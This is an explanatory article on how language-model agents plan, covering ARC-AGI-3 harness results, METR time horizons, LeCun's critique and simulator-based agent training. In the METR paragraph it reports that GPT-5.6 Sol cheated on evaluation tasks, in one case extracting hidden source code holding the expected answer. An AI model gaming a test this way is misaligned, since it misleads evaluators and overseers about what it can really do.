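PlanBench supplies the rules and the goal. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games, supplies neither, so an agent has to find out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports a score of 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With a second harness, which manages the model's context in the way its provider designed, it scored 99.9 per cent. (OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.)

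The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. Under the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider's harness also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The scores rise with the amount of reasoning in one case and hardly change in the other:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
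| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

So most of the failures under the standard harness probably came from losing earlier work. An agent that forgets what a switch does has to figure it out again. OpenAI had found much the same with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game with its reasoning preserved, although no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

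ARC Prize also reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models". Astra wrote the mechanics down as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan its actions. This is the clearest published description of a language-model agent building a model and planning with it, but it is not an experiment. Nobody appears to have altered a rule in Astra's notes to see whether its moves changed accordingly.

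Astra's low action count is further evidence of foresight, because an agent that relied on trial and error would need many attempts. Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The games are closed and deterministic, though, so an agent that finds a rule can rely on it from then on.

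### Task length and simulation depth

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task that it is predicted to complete half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, and not the time the agent takes. To estimate the horizon, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve to the results, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can be written as

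P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 16 hours and β = 1, an agent would complete a 16-hour task half the time and a four-hour task 80 per cent of the time.

In spring 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", about the longest METR's tasks could measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the metric, gave OpenAI's o3 a time horizon of around 110 minutes. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

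The 16-hour figure does not show how far ahead Mythos can see, because a task's length does not determine how much lookahead it needs. A translator may spend 16 hours on a report by taking one paragraph at a time, while a chess player may look eight moves ahead in two minutes. A long software task typically consists of many small changes, most of which the agent can test and undo. The original paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes would lengthen an agent's horizon even if it never simulated more than one step, as in the 100-step task above.

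An agent can also complete a long task by avoiding the work. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, and that the model's result depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Copying that answer requires no simulation of the problem, even though a person might need hours to work it out.

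If agents rely heavily on feedback, they should do worse where feedback is slow or hard to interpret. The November results fit this prediction. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But these results could also arise because developers find it easier to train models on tasks that a computer can check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, because real work is messier than a benchmark.

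### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, maintains that language models lack what planning needs. He left Meta in 2025 to found AMI, a company that builds world models, so his interest in the question is commercial as well as scientific. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling large language models a dead end in July 2026. He grants that they are good at writing code, but says this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (The News International, *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*).

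Yann LeCun argued in Seoul in October 2026 that predicting the next word works for code and mathematics because their sequences are fairly predictable, while most information about the real world is not. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he therefore wants systems that learn physical and causal regularities and predict the results of actions. He points out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while no fully self-driving car exists. Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* adds the argument that errors accumulate exponentially in a model that writes one token at a time.

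The opposing case is that next-word prediction describes a model's training and output, but not what it computes in between. Learning what actions do helps a model continue a record of someone's actions and their results. The taxi network learned a usable street map this way, from lists of turns alone. A model that can predict results can also plan by writing out its predictions, without a separate planner.

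Errors accumulate in long outputs, as they do in long rollouts, but not necessarily fast enough to rule out planning. With independent errors and 99 per cent accuracy per step, a 200-step plan would be valid only 13 per cent of the time. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* reports several valid plans of more than 200 steps, so in domains with exact rules the best models must either make very few errors or catch them while they reason. An agent that receives feedback can also correct errors after acting.

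His claim that these models can't predict the results of actions is too strong if he means it for all environments. Disguised planning problems require a model to work out from the rules what unfamiliar actions do, and ARC-AGI-3 requires it to discover the rules as well. Astra's high scores with few actions would be very hard to explain if it could not predict what its moves would do. The criticism that language models lack persistent memory has more support, because Astra's score depended heavily on what the harness preserved. But changing the software around the model was enough to fix the memory problem within a game, without a new kind of network.

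None of these tests involves a body, friction or a noisy camera, the conditions in which LeCun expects language models to fail. Blocks in Blocksworld never slip, and a switch in ARC-AGI-3 does the same thing every time. The taxi study also modestly supports his approach. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small networks trained on random walks. One also had to predict its own next latent state, much as AMI's planned models would make predictions in a space of compressed representations. On streets held out of the probe's training, the probe correctly decoded where a turn leads 94.8 per cent of the time from the network with this extra task and 81.9 per cent from the other. Their success rates with detours were almost the same, at 78.5 per cent for the network with the extra task and 77.5 per cent for the other.

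## Giving language-model agents a simulator

An engineer who doubts a language model's predictions about its actions can give it a separate world model, which researchers often call a simulator. The agent proposes a few actions, the simulator predicts the result of each, a scorer rates those results, and the agent carries out the action whose predicted result is rated highest. It then reads the real result and starts again. TD-MPC2 uses much the same loop to control simulated bodies, but a language-model agent's states and actions are usually text.

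### A click that can't be undone

Suppose the traveller who wanted a flight to Lisbon also has a suitcase. The agent has reached the payment page for a €95 ticket that covers only hand luggage, and it considers three possible clicks.

| Proposed click | Predicted page | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay now" | Booking confirmed, hand luggage only, no refunds | 0.02 |
| "Add a bag" | Same payment page, suitcase included, total €125 | 0.90 |
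| "Back" | List of flights | 0.70 |

The agent clicks "Add a bag", reads the real page and runs the loop again. This time the simulator predicts that "Pay now" will lead to the booking the traveller wants, so the agent pays. The rule it follows is

chosen action = argmaxₐ V(W(s, a))

where W(s, a) is the page that the simulator predicts after action a, and V is the estimated chance of eventual success from that page. This is the H-step rule with H = 1 and no reward along the way.

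Each part of the loop can fail separately. If the agent never proposes "Add a bag", the loop can't select it. If the predicted confirmation page leaves out the luggage allowance, "Pay now" may get the highest score. The scorer may also fail to account for the allowance on a correctly predicted page. Two of the three clicks are easy to reverse, so the agent could have tried them for real. The simulator is most useful for "Pay now", where a real trial would cost €95.

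### Choosing a predictor

RAP (Hao and colleagues, 2023) uses one language model both to choose actions and to predict their results, while a tree search decides which sequences of actions to extend, according to *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Two later systems, WebDreamer and WMA, applied the idea to websites. The title of the WebDreamer paper is a question about whether a language model is "secretly a world model of the internet". WMA learns how web pages change and uses its predictions to guide each decision, but leaves the agent's own policy frozen, according to *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

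Without special training, a language model can predict a good deal about what actions do, for example that a drawer will open. It can predict less about what a particular website will show, and can hardly guess which products a search will return. Liu and colleagues compared RAP with ReAct, a standard way of prompting an agent to alternate written reasoning with actions, using three small language models. RAP did better than ReAct with all three on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. It did worse with all three on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where with one of the models RAP scored 12.4 per cent and ReAct 18.6 per cent.

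The engineer can also train a language model on records of actions and their results. Zhu expects this training to improve on the knowledge a model picks up from general text.

A third option is to have a language model write a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The rules that GPT-6 Astra wrote down for the ARC-AGI-3 games come close to this. A program can apply the same rule thousands of times without drifting, and an engineer can check it against logged results. It suits a shop's delivery charges or the rules of a puzzle, but it can't list products that are missing from its data. (Meta's CWM, despite the "code world model" label, is a language model for research on writing code.)

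### How well language models simulate text environments

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests what training adds to language models used as simulators in five text environments. Given the actions and responses so far and a new action, the simulator predicts the environment's next response and whether the task has succeeded. The researchers fine-tuned small models on runs recorded mostly with GPT-4o as the agent, using 40,000 runs each for ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld and 70,000 for WebShop. The table gives the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the real response.

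| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| ScienceWorld (school experiments) | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 0 | 0 | 48.9 |

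Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, so relevant training evidently matters more here than general ability. The near-perfect scores need qualifying, because in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld the simulator received a full description of the starting state, which could include the contents of closed drawers. An agent in a real kitchen would not have this description. Gao and colleagues trained a simulator for ALFWorld that was given only the agent's own history. It exactly predicted 99.7 per cent of the responses that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26 per cent of those that revealed new objects.

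A simulator's accuracy on single steps doesn't guarantee that a long sequence of actions will work in the real environment. Li and colleagues therefore let seven agents complete whole tasks inside the simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the replays' success rate by the agent's success rate when it worked in the real environment from the start. For example, GPT-4o succeeded in 29.4 per cent of real WebShop tasks, but its replayed actions succeeded in 16.5 per cent, a ratio of 0.56.

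With the fine-tuned Qwen model as simulator, the average ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in ScienceWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. The ratio was high in TextWorld despite the simulator's lower accuracy there, because a prediction can use different words and still describe the right state. In WebShop, the simulator has to invent search results, and a plan to buy an invented product fails. When the researchers started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose to nearly 1. Since searching does no harm, an agent could run real searches and simulate only the later steps.

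The ratio can hide errors because it compares overall success rates, not results on each task. GPT-4o-mini completed every TextWorld task inside the simulator, but only 69 per cent of its action sequences worked in the real game. The simulator had learned from GPT-4o's behaviour, and weaker agents do things that GPT-4o rarely does. In a smaller experiment in ScienceWorld, replacing 4,000 GPT-4o training runs with 1,000 from each of four agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81, although GPT-4o-mini was not one of the four.

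Li and colleagues also tested the simulator on an irreversible action, checking out in WebShop, which ends the task. Before each purchase, the agent simulated the result and bought the product only if the simulator predicted success. With at most two such checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7 to 33.3 per cent, GPT-5's from 51.0 to 53.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61 to 62 per cent. Allowing more checks did not reliably help. With up to 50, GPT-5's success rate was 51.5 per cent.

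This is a useful result for weaker agents, but the simulator both predicted pages and acted as the scorer, since it had learned from logged purchases which ones counted as successes. The comparison was with agents that made no check, so it doesn't show how much an agent would gain from just rereading the order before paying.

### Agents that ignore or misuse a simulator

Li and colleagues decided in advance when the agent would use its simulator. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide. They tested nine vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban puzzles.

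The simulator in these tasks was an exact copy of the environment. An agent could try an action in the copy, see the result, and then choose an action in the original. Since the predictions were always right, any failure to benefit had to come from how the agent used them or from the rules of the test. The researchers compared a mode in which the simulator was optional with one in which the agent wasn't told it existed. The usage figures below count episodes in which the agent called the simulator at least once.

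| Model | Episodes with simulator use | Success, simulator hidden | Success, simulator optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.1% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.1% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53.2% | 40% | 34% |
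| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.1% | 37% | 33% |

Only the two GPT-5 models improved, and not by much. The published usage rates imply 684 episodes per model, so a gain of one or two points could easily be chance. GPT-5's clearest gain was on the frozen lake, where its success rate rose from 77 to 89 per cent. The paper's abstract says performance fell by up to 5 per cent, but the average for Llama 4 Maverick, which used the simulator most, fell by 8 percentage points. In a third mode, where the agent had to simulate each action before taking it, average success was lower in every task than in the hidden mode.

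The abstract also reports that some agents called the simulator in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. That figure comes from a separate set of tests, in which the models answered questions about images and could call a video generator to show a scene. GPT-4o called it in 0.2 per cent of cases and GPT-5 never did. Access to the generator changed each model's average accuracy by at most about one point.

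Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused about 15 per cent of the predicted rollouts. They sorted the failures with GPT-4o's help. In the action tasks, agents often looped or kept replanning without making progress. Many used the simulator to confirm a single guess rather than to compare alternatives. For example, an agent in a locked room might repeatedly simulate breaking down the door but never simulate crawling through the air vent. Agents that called the simulator more often succeeded less often, but this may be partly because they called it more on hard tasks.

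The rules of the test may explain some of the decline. In the published procedure, simulated and real steps count towards the same limit, so an agent that simulates every move can make only half as many real moves. The models also weren't trained to use the simulator and had only instructions and examples in their prompts. They all date from 2025 or earlier.

An exact simulator can help considerably if the agent doesn't have to manage it. Gao and colleagues had a small language model play ALFWorld, sampling four actions at every step. A copy of the game supplied the real result of each action, and a critic network picked the one with the highest estimated chance of success. The success rate was 70.4 per cent, compared with 56.9 per cent when the agent took the action it had sampled most often. The tasks and models differ from those of Qian and colleagues, but the contrast suggests that deciding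 when to simulate and what to conclude is a separate skill.

Some of this gain came from revealing hidden objects to the critic. When the researchers removed newly revealed objects from the results given to the critic, success fell to 59.1 per cent. A copy of the environment can show what is in a closed cupboard before the agent opens it, whereas a learned simulator's output would be only a guess.

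### Training agents to look ahead

Several methods published in 2026 train language models to make better use of predictions.

**Choosing how far to look.** In Imagine-then-Plan, an agent decides at each step how many future steps to simulate, from none to a maximum of five in ALFWorld. It then reads the simulated sequence before it chooses a real action. To create training examples, Liu and colleagues start with an expert's action a* and find the number of simulated steps k that maximises

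ln P(a* | state, k simulated steps) − λk

where λ is a penalty for each step. Suppose the agent would give the expert's action a probability of 0.3 with no simulation, 0.5 after one step, 0.7 after two and 0.75 after three. With λ = 0.2, the scores are −1.20, −0.89, −0.76 and −0.89, so the agent learns to simulate two steps here. Reinforcement learning then refines both this choice and the actions. Among agents with a fixed number of steps, success peaked at three, because longer simulations contained more errors.

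**Writing a forecast.** Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, do without a separate simulator. Before each action, their agent writes what it expects to happen and how likely it is to succeed. They found that teaching a model to write such forecasts late in training mostly taught it the format, and the forecasts themselves were often wrong. They therefore added forecasts to the 200 billion tokens of agent records that the model reads at an earlier stage. They then taught it the format, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward forecasts that came true and confidence that matched the outcome. The confidence reward is

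I − (q − I)²

where q is the stated chance of success and I is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that writes 0.9 gets 0.99 if it succeeds and −0.81 if it fails. On average, it does best by stating its true chance of success.

**Predicting as a side task.** When an agent practises by trial and error, the environment responds to every action, but ordinary reinforcement learning trains only on the actions and rewards. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains the same network to predict those responses as well, though the agent doesn't simulate anything when it acts. This extra training gets less weight as the agent's success rate rises, and it puts little weight on text that nobody could predict. If the network gives a random product code a probability of 0.01, for example, the method pushes it to learn the code only a hundredth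 as hard as standard language-model training would. With standard training on the responses, the agent did worse than one with no prediction training.

Gao and colleagues' method, WM-PPO, adds a simulator to PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that already includes a critic. At each step in training, the agent samples several actions and carries out one. The simulator predicts the result of each, and the critic rates the predictions, so the agent also learns from the actions it didn't take. The critic ranked only 57 per cent of pairs of actions correctly overall, but 71 per cent of the quarter whose ratings differed most. WM-PPO therefore gives more weight to rating differences of a size that has tended to match real outcomes. Once trained, the agent acts without the simulator or the critic.

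| Method | Simulates when it acts? | Success without and with the method | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, agent without extra training | Yes | 19.3% → 41.4% (ALFWorld) | Training a simulator, and running it during the task |
| Liu and colleagues, trained agent | Yes | 70.7% → 88.6% (ALFWorld) | As above, plus 35.6 GPU-hours of training; about 14 seconds per action |
| Zhang and colleagues | Writes its own forecast | 46.1% → 50.6% (search questions) | Forecasts for the training records, and extra text at each step |
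| Lu and colleagues | No | 70.0% → 77.9% (ALFWorld) | About 2% more training time and memory |
| Gao and colleagues | No | 63.5% → 87.5% (ALFWorld) | A simulator, extra predictions and extra practice runs during training |

The rows use different language models and baselines, so the gains can't be used to rank the methods. The gains also vary within each study. Lu and colleagues' method added only one point in ALFWorld, from 90.8 to 91.8 per cent, when used with a larger model and a stronger reinforcement-learning algorithm. But it raised a small Llama model from 4.0 to 62.2 per cent in WebShop, because the model had almost never succeeded in ordinary training and so had few successes to learn from.

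### Better decisions or better training

Before building their full method, Gao and colleagues made the most direct comparison between using a simulator during play and using it for training. They first used a learned simulator and a critic to choose among the agent's four sampled actions during play, which raised success in ALFWorld from 56.9 to 66.4 per cent. They then used the same kind of choice to train the agent. If the preferred action was one of the four samples, it received a credit of 0.75 and each of the others −0.25. After one round of training, the agent acted alone and succeeded 65.3 per cent of the time, up from 57.1 per cent. Training therefore achieved nearly all of the gain from simulating during play. Training towards the most common of the four actions instead brought no improvement, so the benefit came from the predicted consequences.

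Lu and colleagues' agent never simulates during play, so its entire gain comes from training. As a control, the researchers shuffled the environment's responses so that they no longer matched the actions. Success in ALFWorld was 72.2 per cent with shuffled responses, 77.9 per cent with correct ones and 70.0 per cent with no prediction training. The agent trained with correct responses must have learned something about what its actions do, and not just benefited from reading more text.

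Zhang and colleagues' results are more favourable to foresight at the moment of choice. They trained agents with and without forecasts in the early records, and with and without written forecasts before each action. With the same standard reinforcement learning at the end, the average scores on search questions were:

| | Ordinary early training | Early training with forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts without writing a forecast | 46.1 | 45.2 |
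| Agent writes a forecast first | 47.0 | 49.1 |

Early training with forecasts helped only the agents that later wrote forecasts themselves. Adding rewards for accurate forecasts raised the score further, to 50.6. In mathematics, however, the four averages ranged only from 27.8 to 28.4 per cent. An agent that writes a forecast also writes more before it acts, so some of the benefit may come from the additional reasoning rather than the forecast itself.

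Imagine-then-Plan combines both sources of improvement. Without extra training, its agent scored 41.4 per cent, against 36.4 per cent for an agent that had no simulator but used a similar amount of computation to choose among several candidate actions. That five-point gain is a better estimate of what simulation adds during play than the 22 points in the table above. The trained agent scored 71.4 per cent without the final reinforcement learning, hardly more than the 70.7 per cent of an agent that had only imitated experts. The published comparisons don't include an otherwise identical agent given the same reinforcement learning without simulation, so they can't separate the effect of learning to use the simulator from that of learning the task.

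Hamrick and colleagues similarly found that most of the benefit of search in MuZero came from its use in training. On familiar tasks, a language-model agent can likewise learn much of what a simulator would predict, and then act faster. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that using predictions only in training keeps the agent's outputs short but gives up simulation before each action. A separate simulator is also useful when engineers can't retrain the agent. *Seer* (2026), for example, predicts the responses of research tools so that an unmodified agent can compare possible calls before making one.

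Most of these tests hold the rules fixed and vary the task or the surroundings. Lu and colleagues' agent kept its advantage in unfamiliar ALFWorld environments, where it succeeded 76.3 per cent of the time, against 66.7 per cent without prediction training. But actions had the same effects in those environments, so a sink in a new kitchen still cleaned plates. If an online shop changed its "Continue" button to charge the customer immediately, an agent trained on the old site and a simulator trained on the same records would both predict another page before payment. A notice on the page might correct either of them, but these studies did not test that.
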